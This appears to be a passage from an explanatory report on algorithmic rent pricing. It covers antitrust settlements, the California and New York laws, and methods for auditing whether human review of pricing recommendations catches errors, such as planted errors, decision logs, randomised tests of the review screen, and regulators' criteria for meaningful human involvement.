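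Pinnacle, another large apartment manager, reached a proposed settlement in September 2026. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) says that under the settlement, Pinnacle couldn't use outside software with rent floors or limits on recommended cuts based on competitors' rents. The statement's account of the software restrictions doesn't mention requirements or rewards for accepting prices.

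### California's ban on coercion

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to hotels, shops and other businesses as well as landlords. It prohibits anyone from using or distributing a common pricing algorithm if they coerce "another person to set or adopt a recommended price" for the same or similar products.

A common pricing algorithm is any method used by two or more people that relies on competitor data to recommend or influence a price. The data need not be confidential, so a hotel system that collects competitors' rates from public websites could qualify if at least two hotels use it, but a system that uses only each hotel's own bookings would not. Yardi's Revenue IQ might qualify if a landlord sets it to track nearby rents, even though a California judge found that it can't use one client's data to price another's apartments.

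A separate clause prohibits using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy. The coercion clause doesn't require an agreement among competitors, so a vendor could break it by threatening a single client. The law also makes conspiracy claims easier to start, because a complaint in California no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. Defendants often argue that landlords who were free to reject a price can't have conspired to adopt it.

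The law doesn't define "coerce". In ordinary use, the word implies force or a threat, something stronger than persuasion or inconvenience. Whether the law covers each of the following three designs depends on what the word means.

If a vendor turns on auto-accept during setup and the hotel never turns it off, the vendor's conduct is hard to describe as coercion when the hotel could change the setting in a few seconds and lose nothing. That holds even though auto-accept may be a bad default and may put hundreds of unreviewed prices into effect. The vendor would have a weaker defense if the hotel had to ask permission to turn the setting off, or lost technical support when it did.

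Suppose instead that the software requires a written reason for each rejection. Three minutes of typing discourages a busy manager, but she can still reject the price if she spends the time. On its own, this probably isn't coercion either. It would come closer to coercion if the vendor could refuse her reason and keep its own price in place. The vendor would be in a much worse position under the RealPage settlement, because a required reason only has to impede the manager to violate it.

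The clearest case of pressure is a contract that penalizes a landlord for rejecting recommended prices. If a landlord pays $50,000 a year for the software and the vendor adds a 10% surcharge when the acceptance rate falls below 80%, the landlord pays an extra $5,000 for using its own judgment. A court could reasonably call that coercion, particularly if the landlord couldn't easily switch to another product.

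The vendor might try to get around this by raising the price to $55,000 and offering a $5,000 rebate to landlords who reach 80%. Every landlord would pay the same as before, but a rebate looks more like an inducement than a threat. The RealPage settlement bans both versions. Under the California law, the result could depend on whether a court looks at the wording of the contract or at what the landlord pays.

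The clause may also matter to hotel chains, because a franchisee is usually a separate business. Marriott only advises franchisees to avoid "excessive overrides". A chain would take a much larger risk if it threatened to end a California hotel's franchise for repeatedly overriding software that used competitor data.

### New York's broader ban and the injunction

New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only residential rents. It prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents based on recommendations from software that performs a "coordinating function", which means collecting prices or similar information from two or more landlords, analysing it and recommending rents or other lease terms. The law also applies to companies that knowingly or recklessly help landlords agree not to compete, for instance by licensing such software to them.

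Under this test, it does not matter whether the software pressures users to accept its prices. A landlord whose manager studies every recommendation for ten minutes and rejects half of them could still break the law by basing the other rents on the software's advice, and making recommendations easier to reject would not change that. The rule avoids the question of how much friction is too much. It also covers rents set without accepting a recommendation, if the landlord still based them on it.

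In September 2026, a court issued a preliminary injunction against the law on free-speech grounds, and the state has asked it to reconsider. The court thought the challenge likely enough to succeed that it stopped enforcement while the case continues.

The design of the approval step could affect a vendor's argument that its rent recommendations are protected speech. A recommended rent that a manager reads and can reject resembles a consultant's advice. If auto-accept publishes the rent before anyone sees it, the software is closer to setting a price than giving an opinion about one. A vendor that wants free-speech protection therefore has a reason to make sure someone reads its recommendations.

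### Where the RealPage cases stand

The federal case against RealPage began in August 2024, and the government added landlords as defendants in January 2025. The Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc* also lists proposed settlements with Cortland in January 2025, Greystar in August 2025 and LivCor in December 2025. Courthouse News reported that the judge had approved the Greystar settlement.

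The states' claims against RealPage continue. MLex's headline in May included the states in the settlement, but the North Carolina attorney general's office told WSOC-TV that its case was still active. RealPage has argued that the federal settlement leaves the states with nothing to sue over. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that the states asked the court to reject that argument. Nine states have separately settled with Greystar and LivCor for $7 million each. The court entered the LivCor judgment in June 2026, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

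Renters' class actions have produced much more money. In October 2026, a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million, covering claims against dozens of landlords (Law360, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). The settlements cover people who rented at properties licensed to use RealPage's pricing software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official settlement site (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). The settling companies deny wrongdoing but agreed to change their business practices. In *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026), a legal expert cautioned that the approval is "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing.

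## Testing whether human review changes prices

*Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output and 67% reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported, so they don't show whether the checkers would notice a mistake.

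In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two ways to assess human oversight. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the reviewer has had training and that a stop button exists. This takes few resources, but an organisation can pass even if its review doesn't work. The auditor can instead test whether reviewers notice and correct wrong outputs, which takes expertise and may have to be repeated in each setting. Langer and colleagues suggest adding such tests when a checklist gives no clear answer. An audit of a pricing system can follow the same order, starting with existing records and moving on to experiments.

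### List every route to a published price

Suppose a landlord's rents changed 1,000 times in a quarter. The auditor asks the vendor how each change took effect and gets these figures.

| Route | Rent changes | What a person did |
|---|---|---|
| Individual review | 150 | Accepted or changed that price |
| Bulk acceptance | 350 | Clicked once for a whole list |
| Auto-accept | 400 | Nothing |
| Partial auto-accept | 100 | Nothing |

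Half the price changes took effect without anyone's action. People reviewed 35% in bulk lists and only 15% individually. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see one at a time and 10% of those in a bulk list. If errors are equally common in all three groups, the landlord catches 12.5% of them (0.15 × 60% + 0.35 × 10%). If it tested only the individual reviews, it would report 60%.

For the same reason, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring the whole system. It proposes that companies whose AI agents do research report the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both automated monitors and human reviewers.

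The auditor should also count recommendations that lapsed, because a rent that stayed the same may not have been reviewed either. The auditor can then take 20 rents from the landlord's website and trace each one back to the last person who acted on it. This can reveal routes missing from the vendor's list, such as a seasonal adjustment that the software makes after approval.

### Read the logs

The time per decision is a useful first measure. If a manager accepts twelve rents in 30 seconds, she has spent 2.5 seconds on each and can't have looked at the comparable apartments. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a piece of writing, four of them deliberately flawed. Among students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion, those who accepted all eight took a median of 53 seconds, compared with about 120 for the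 others. But an experienced manager may recognise a sound rent quickly, and a long time may only mean that the manager left the screen open during a phone call.

Rejected increases and rejected cuts need to be counted separately. If a manager rejects 5 of 100 recommended increases and 30 of 100 recommended cuts, her overall rejection rate of 17.5% doesn't show that she rarely stops a rent from rising.

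The auditor can put the spread in proportion by calculating how much of each recommended change the manager adopted:

share adopted = (final price − old price) / (recommended price − old price)

If the current rent is $2,000, the software recommends $2,050, and the manager sets $2,030, she has adopted 60% of the recommended change. She would score 0% for keeping the old rent and 100% for accepting the recommendation. The auditor should leave out recommended changes of only a few dollars, because rounding can greatly distort their percentages.

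The settings log should show who entered each limit and when, so the auditor can identify any limits that the vendor's employee entered on installation day and nobody has changed since.

The ICO has treated routine agreement as a warning sign for years. According to Data Protection Report (2019), organisations' risk reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. An auditor can use the logs to choose whose decisions to examine, but needs cases with known answers to find out whether those reviewers notice mistakes.

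### Plant known errors

Many airports already test their staff this way. Their software projects stored X-ray images of guns and bombs onto images of real baggage, and screeners get feedback on whether they found them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport found 88% of these images. EU rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test before returning to work if they fall below a minimum. Pistillo and colleagues point out that American clinical laboratories face a similar test, in which they must process samples with known results that the regulator doesn't disclose to them.

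In pricing software, the auditor could plant a rent based on the wrong number of bedrooms, a forecast with a week of applications missing, or a comparison with a building that has just been renovated. Some errors should make the rent too high and others too low. A second person should confirm that each price is wrong and that the reviewer could find out why, because missing an error that nobody could have seen doesn't count as failing the test. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), error detection depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work.

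An auditor can plant errors most safely in a separate test copy of the software, though managers will know that they are being tested. Planting errors in the live system is more realistic, but the software must then block a planted price from being published even if the manager accepts it. The old rent should stay in place while the genuine recommendation goes back to the manager. The auditor should test the block on an apartment that isn't for rent before relying on it.

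Suppose the auditor plants 40 errors among 2,000 recommendations. Reviewers accept 1,940 (97%) and reject 60, including 6 of the planted errors. Their detection rate is 6/40, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 29%.

The 97% acceptance rate is almost useless for judging the review, because reviewers could reach it by catching all 40 errors and rejecting 20 other prices, or by catching no errors and rejecting 60 sound prices. RealPage's 40–50% acceptance rate has the same weakness. The detection rate is informative because the auditor knows that all 40 planted prices were wrong. Reviewers who rejected 60 prices at random would have caught about one of them. These reviewers caught six, so they did notice something, but they let the other 34 through.

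The other 54 rejections also need checking. In the experiment in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), some participants rejected advice they knew to be 85% accurate in favour of their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time. A manager could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. The auditor should therefore include some recommendations that an independent reviewer has judged sound, and count how many of those the manager rejects.

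A rejection stops an error only if no one gets it reversed. If a supervisor or the vendor's advisor persuades managers to reverse two of their six correct rejections, the landlord has stopped only 10% of the errors. The auditor should follow each planted price until the point where it would have been published.

The average may combine very different results. If ten of the 40 errors were misplaced digits and reviewers caught five of those, they caught only one of the 30 subtler errors. Minimum and maximum prices would have stopped the misplaced digits anyway, so the review would add very little.

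With 40 errors, the confidence interval is 22 points wide. If 160 errors were planted and reviewers caught 24, the interval would narrow to about 10% to 21%. Both intervals assume the misses are independent, so if one careless manager reviewed most of the planted prices, the true uncertainty is greater.

### Keep the test realistic

Reviewers may recognise a planted error because it looks artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 airport screeners to rate 600 test images, and 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images of loose items in a tray and 8% for images of bags. A pricing auditor could make a similar mistake by planting a recommendation for a floor plan with no vacancies. Pistillo and colleagues warn that tests of this kind probably overstate real detection, because people behave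 differently when they suspect a test. A 15% detection rate may therefore be higher than the rate for real errors, unless the planted errors were harder to spot.

How often errors appear also affects the result. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon or a tumour. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that nothing was there, although their ability to distinguish targets from other objects didn't reliably change. The smaller studies found larger effects, so the average may be exaggerated. In most of the rare-target conditions, 2–5% of cases contained a target. Forty errors in 2,000 prices is 2%, which is close to ordinary work if errors are uncommon. A test in which a third of the prices were wrong would make managers look more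 alert than they normally are.

People can fail to catch a system's errors even when the errors are frequent. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. Since experience didn't prevent the drop, a landlord should include its senior managers in the test.

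Planting errors to measure a review can also improve it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a T or an O among similar letters and added extra trials that always contained a target. In one experiment, this raised detection of the genuine targets from 68.7% to 74.4%. Detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter that appeared in most of the extra trials, and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other letter, though the second increase could be chance. If an auditor plants bedroom errors every quarter, managers may get better at finding bedroom errors and little else, so the type of error planted should change each time.

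Becker and colleagues recommend telling people immediately when they miss a planted target. In an audit, immediate feedback would reveal which prices were planted, so it is better to wait until the test ends. The landlord should then go through the misses with the manager, but shouldn't routinely confirm every sound acceptance, because Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every decision was associated with a stronger tendency to report nothing wrong when targets are rare.

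If detection stays low, planting more errors may not be the best remedy. The 2016 study *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve detection compared with having two people screen the images. A second reviewer could help with large price changes, though having one check every rent would double the review time.

### Vary the design at random

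An auditor can plant errors in the recommendations to test whether reviewers notice mistakes. To measure how much the screen influences ordinary decisions, the auditor has to change the screen and keep the recommendations the same.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that provides a model for this. In it, 2,784 people checked carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants, chosen at random, had to correct any error they flagged, which made rejecting a figure more work than accepting it. This group made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than the others. Performance bonuses had no consistent effect, so a landlord can't count on them to make up for a form that makes rejecting a price extra work.

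A landlord with 40 similar buildings could run a comparable test. Managers in 20 buildings, chosen at random, could reject a price with one click, while the others would keep the existing form, which requires a written explanation. Suppose that after eight weeks, managers with the one-click form have adopted an average of 55% of each recommended change, compared with 80% for those with the existing form. If buildings typically differ from their group's average by 20 points, the 95% confidence interval for the 25-point difference is about 12 to 38 points. This result would mean that the choice of form determines a substantial part of the rent changes.

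The auditor should base this calculation on the 40 buildings, not the thousands of prices within them, because one manager's decisions tend to be similar. A landlord with a single building can instead switch the design at random from one review to the next, but a habit formed under one design may carry over to the other.

The recommendations to the two groups of managers also have to stay comparable. Once the groups set different rents, the software will calculate from different prices and demand, so its recommendations will diverge. The cleanest test is to give both groups the same 100 past recommendations in a test copy of the software.

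An auditor can test the effect of the default by publishing unanswered recommendations in one group and letting them lapse in the other. A large gap in adoption between the groups would show that the default determines many of the rents.

Neither result shows which design leads to better rents. Testing that requires giving both groups planted errors as well as sound recommendations. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, students made better choices when they had to write a reason for each decision to accept or reject a suggestion. They accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% among students who gave no reasons. They accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81%, a difference that could be chance.

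Beck and colleagues added work to only one of the two choices, whereas Tao and colleagues added it to both. That difference may explain why the extra work made review worse in one experiment and better in the other, though the tasks also differed. Giving reasons took time, and students who didn't simply accept everything needed about five minutes for the eight suggestions instead of two minutes. Many of the reasons were thin, such as "worth adding". Half of the suggestions were flawed, a far higher share than a property manager should encounter.

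### Regulators' tests of human involvement

Regulators have written tests of whether a person is really involved in an automated decision. An auditor can borrow from the ones described here, although they were not written for pricing.

Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) explains the phrase with five criteria. The table pairs each criterion with evidence from a pricing audit.

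| ICO criterion | Evidence in a pricing system |
|---|---|
| The person reviews the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome | Times of approval and publication |
| The person can influence the outcome | Overrides that reach the published rent |
| The person has discretion and authority to change it | Permissions, and how often superiors reverse a rejection |
| The person has suitable training and understands the system's limits | Detection rates for different planted errors |
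| The person takes the relevant data into account | Use of the comparable apartments, and the reasons given |

The ICO expects organisations to apply these criteria to every decision and to record how the person was involved. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. By this standard, a landlord that used auto-accept and reviewed a sample of rents afterwards would have no meaningful human involvement in most of its rent decisions.

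Designing the system doesn't count as involvement in a pricing decision, although a person can set a simple rule in advance and let the software apply it. An owner who sets a maximum rent of $2,300 has chosen that limit herself. If the software then picks $2,060, she has only ruled out rents above $2,300.

The British rules cover only decisions about a person that have a legal or similarly significant effect. Setting one rent for every one-bedroom apartment probably falls outside them. A renewal offer based on a tenant's payment history could fall within them, since the ICO lists access to housing and dynamic pricing among the possible effects. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), its guidance is still a draft under consultation and will inform a statutory code of practice.

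Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable those people to understand the system's limits, remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it.

These are good requirements for pricing software too, but most of them concern what the reviewer can do. A landlord could provide override and stop buttons and training on overreliance, and its managers could still miss 34 of 40 planted errors. Langer and colleagues note that without concrete standards, an organisation could defend almost any arrangement as compliant.

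### A specification for a 300-unit landlord

A hypothetical landlord owns one building with 300 apartments, 12 floor plans and an average rent of $2,000. A property manager reviews prices, and a regional manager works for the same owner. About 150 tenants receive a renewal offer each year.

In the table, "trials" means randomised experiments tested this feature, although none involved rents. "Analogy" means the support comes from a less similar task or design, and "judgment" means the choice is based on reasoning about costs and risks.

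| Part | Specification | Basis | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | New rents wait for approval, with reviews every Tuesday and Friday | Judgment | 21 |
| Renewals | The manager reviews each offer individually | Judgment | 5 |
| Limits | The owner sets a minimum and maximum for each floor plan; a second person approves any change above 5%, or above 10% in 90 days, in either direction | Judgment | 12 |
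| Rejection path | One click, for one price or several, exactly as for acceptance | Trials | 0 |
| Display | A range of rents with similar forecast revenue, today's rent, the rent three months ago and checkable facts | Judgment | 0 |
| Own price first | The manager enters a price for one random floor plan per review before seeing the recommendation | Trials | 1 |
| Reasons | A written reason for one unusual price per review, accepted or rejected | Analogy | 5 |
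| Advisor's role | A monthly call about five acceptances and five rejections; no power to change settings or hold up a price | Judgment | 12 |
| Quarterly test | Ten planted errors, and a randomised test of the screen once a year | Analogy | 24 |

The work takes 80 hours a year in total. The manager reviews 12 floor plans 104 times a year, spending a minute on each plan. Each renewal takes two minutes, and each written reason takes three minutes. The limits take an hour every quarter, plus ten minutes from two people for each of about 24 large changes a year. Both managers join the advisor's half-hour call. Each set of planted errors takes five hours to prepare, check and discuss, and the randomised test takes another four.

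At $40 an hour, the 80 hours cost $3,200, while the building collects up to $7.2 million in rent. If one undetected error set five leases $50 a month too low for a year, the owner would lose $3,000, nearly as much as the 80 hours cost. If the error set the rents too high, the five tenants would overpay by $3,000 in total.

Requiring approval suits this building because it has few prices and long leases. But the manager may leave old prices in place, as managers did at the hotels Garcia and colleagues studied. The screen should list any recommendations that have gone unanswered for a week, and the regional manager should review them when the property manager is away. A landlord with 200 floor plans would need more than three hours per review and should probably automate small changes.

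Several of these choices match recommendations in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). It recommends asking for an independent judgment first, showing a range, and requiring reasons for agreement as well as disagreement. It also recommends auditing a sample of agreements and keeping the workload low enough for people to deliberate. The specification requires only one written reason per review because explaining all 12 prices would add 36 minutes.

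The manager sees about 312 recommendations a quarter, so ten planted errors make up roughly 3% of them. One quarter gives only an imprecise estimate of the catch rate. If the manager catches three of the ten errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 60%. The landlord should judge the catch rate on a full year's 40 errors, but it can respond immediately to a serious miss, such as a rent with a missing digit.

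For the yearly randomised test, the software could hide the "accept all" button in half of one quarter's 26 reviews. If the manager adopts a much smaller share of each recommended change when she has to accept prices one by one, the landlord should consider removing the button. With only 26 reviews, a small difference could easily be due to chance.

The owner should decide before the first test how to respond to a poor result. If the manager catches fewer than 20 of the year's 40 errors, for example, the owner could give her more time, correct the display or have someone else do the review. If detection is still around 15% a year later, the owner should tighten the limits, which work whether or not anyone is paying attention, and stop relying on the review to catch bad rents.
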